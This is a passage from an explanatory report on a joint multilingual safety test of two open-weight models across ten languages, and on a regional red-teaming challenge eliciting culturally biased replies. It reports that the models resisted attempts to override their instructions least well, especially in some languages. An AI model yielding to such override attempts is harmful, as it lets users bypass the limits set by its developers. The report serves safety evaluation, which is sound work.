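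The institutes' joint test gives more detail by language, covering Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran up to 699 prompts per language through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Researchers from the participating countries checked the judge's decisions.

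Vij and colleagues counted a reply as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with rates of harmful replies. One model averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7%, though they don't say which results belong to which model. Every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so one can't call a language safe or unsafe without naming the model.

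English did worse than some other languages on privacy, with a rate about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. This suggests that open-weight models can also be less safe in English for some kinds of harm. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the best of several languages will often beat English by chance.

The joint test's results came from a single run per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent. Replies in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili more often contained nonsense, and the institutes added a separate label for replies they couldn't assess. Annotators noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, since a blunt refusal can seem impolite. A fixed list of standard refusals could miss these indirect refusals.

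A country can take part in a test without having much say over what the test measures. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote that part of the analysis, but Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures.

Singapore has also used a method that relies less on translated prompts. In a 2025 challenge, participants from nine countries tried to draw out culturally biased replies in ten Asia-Pacific languages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. People who know a culture can find problems that a fixed test would miss, but their success also depends on their skill and effort, which are hard to keep equal across languages.
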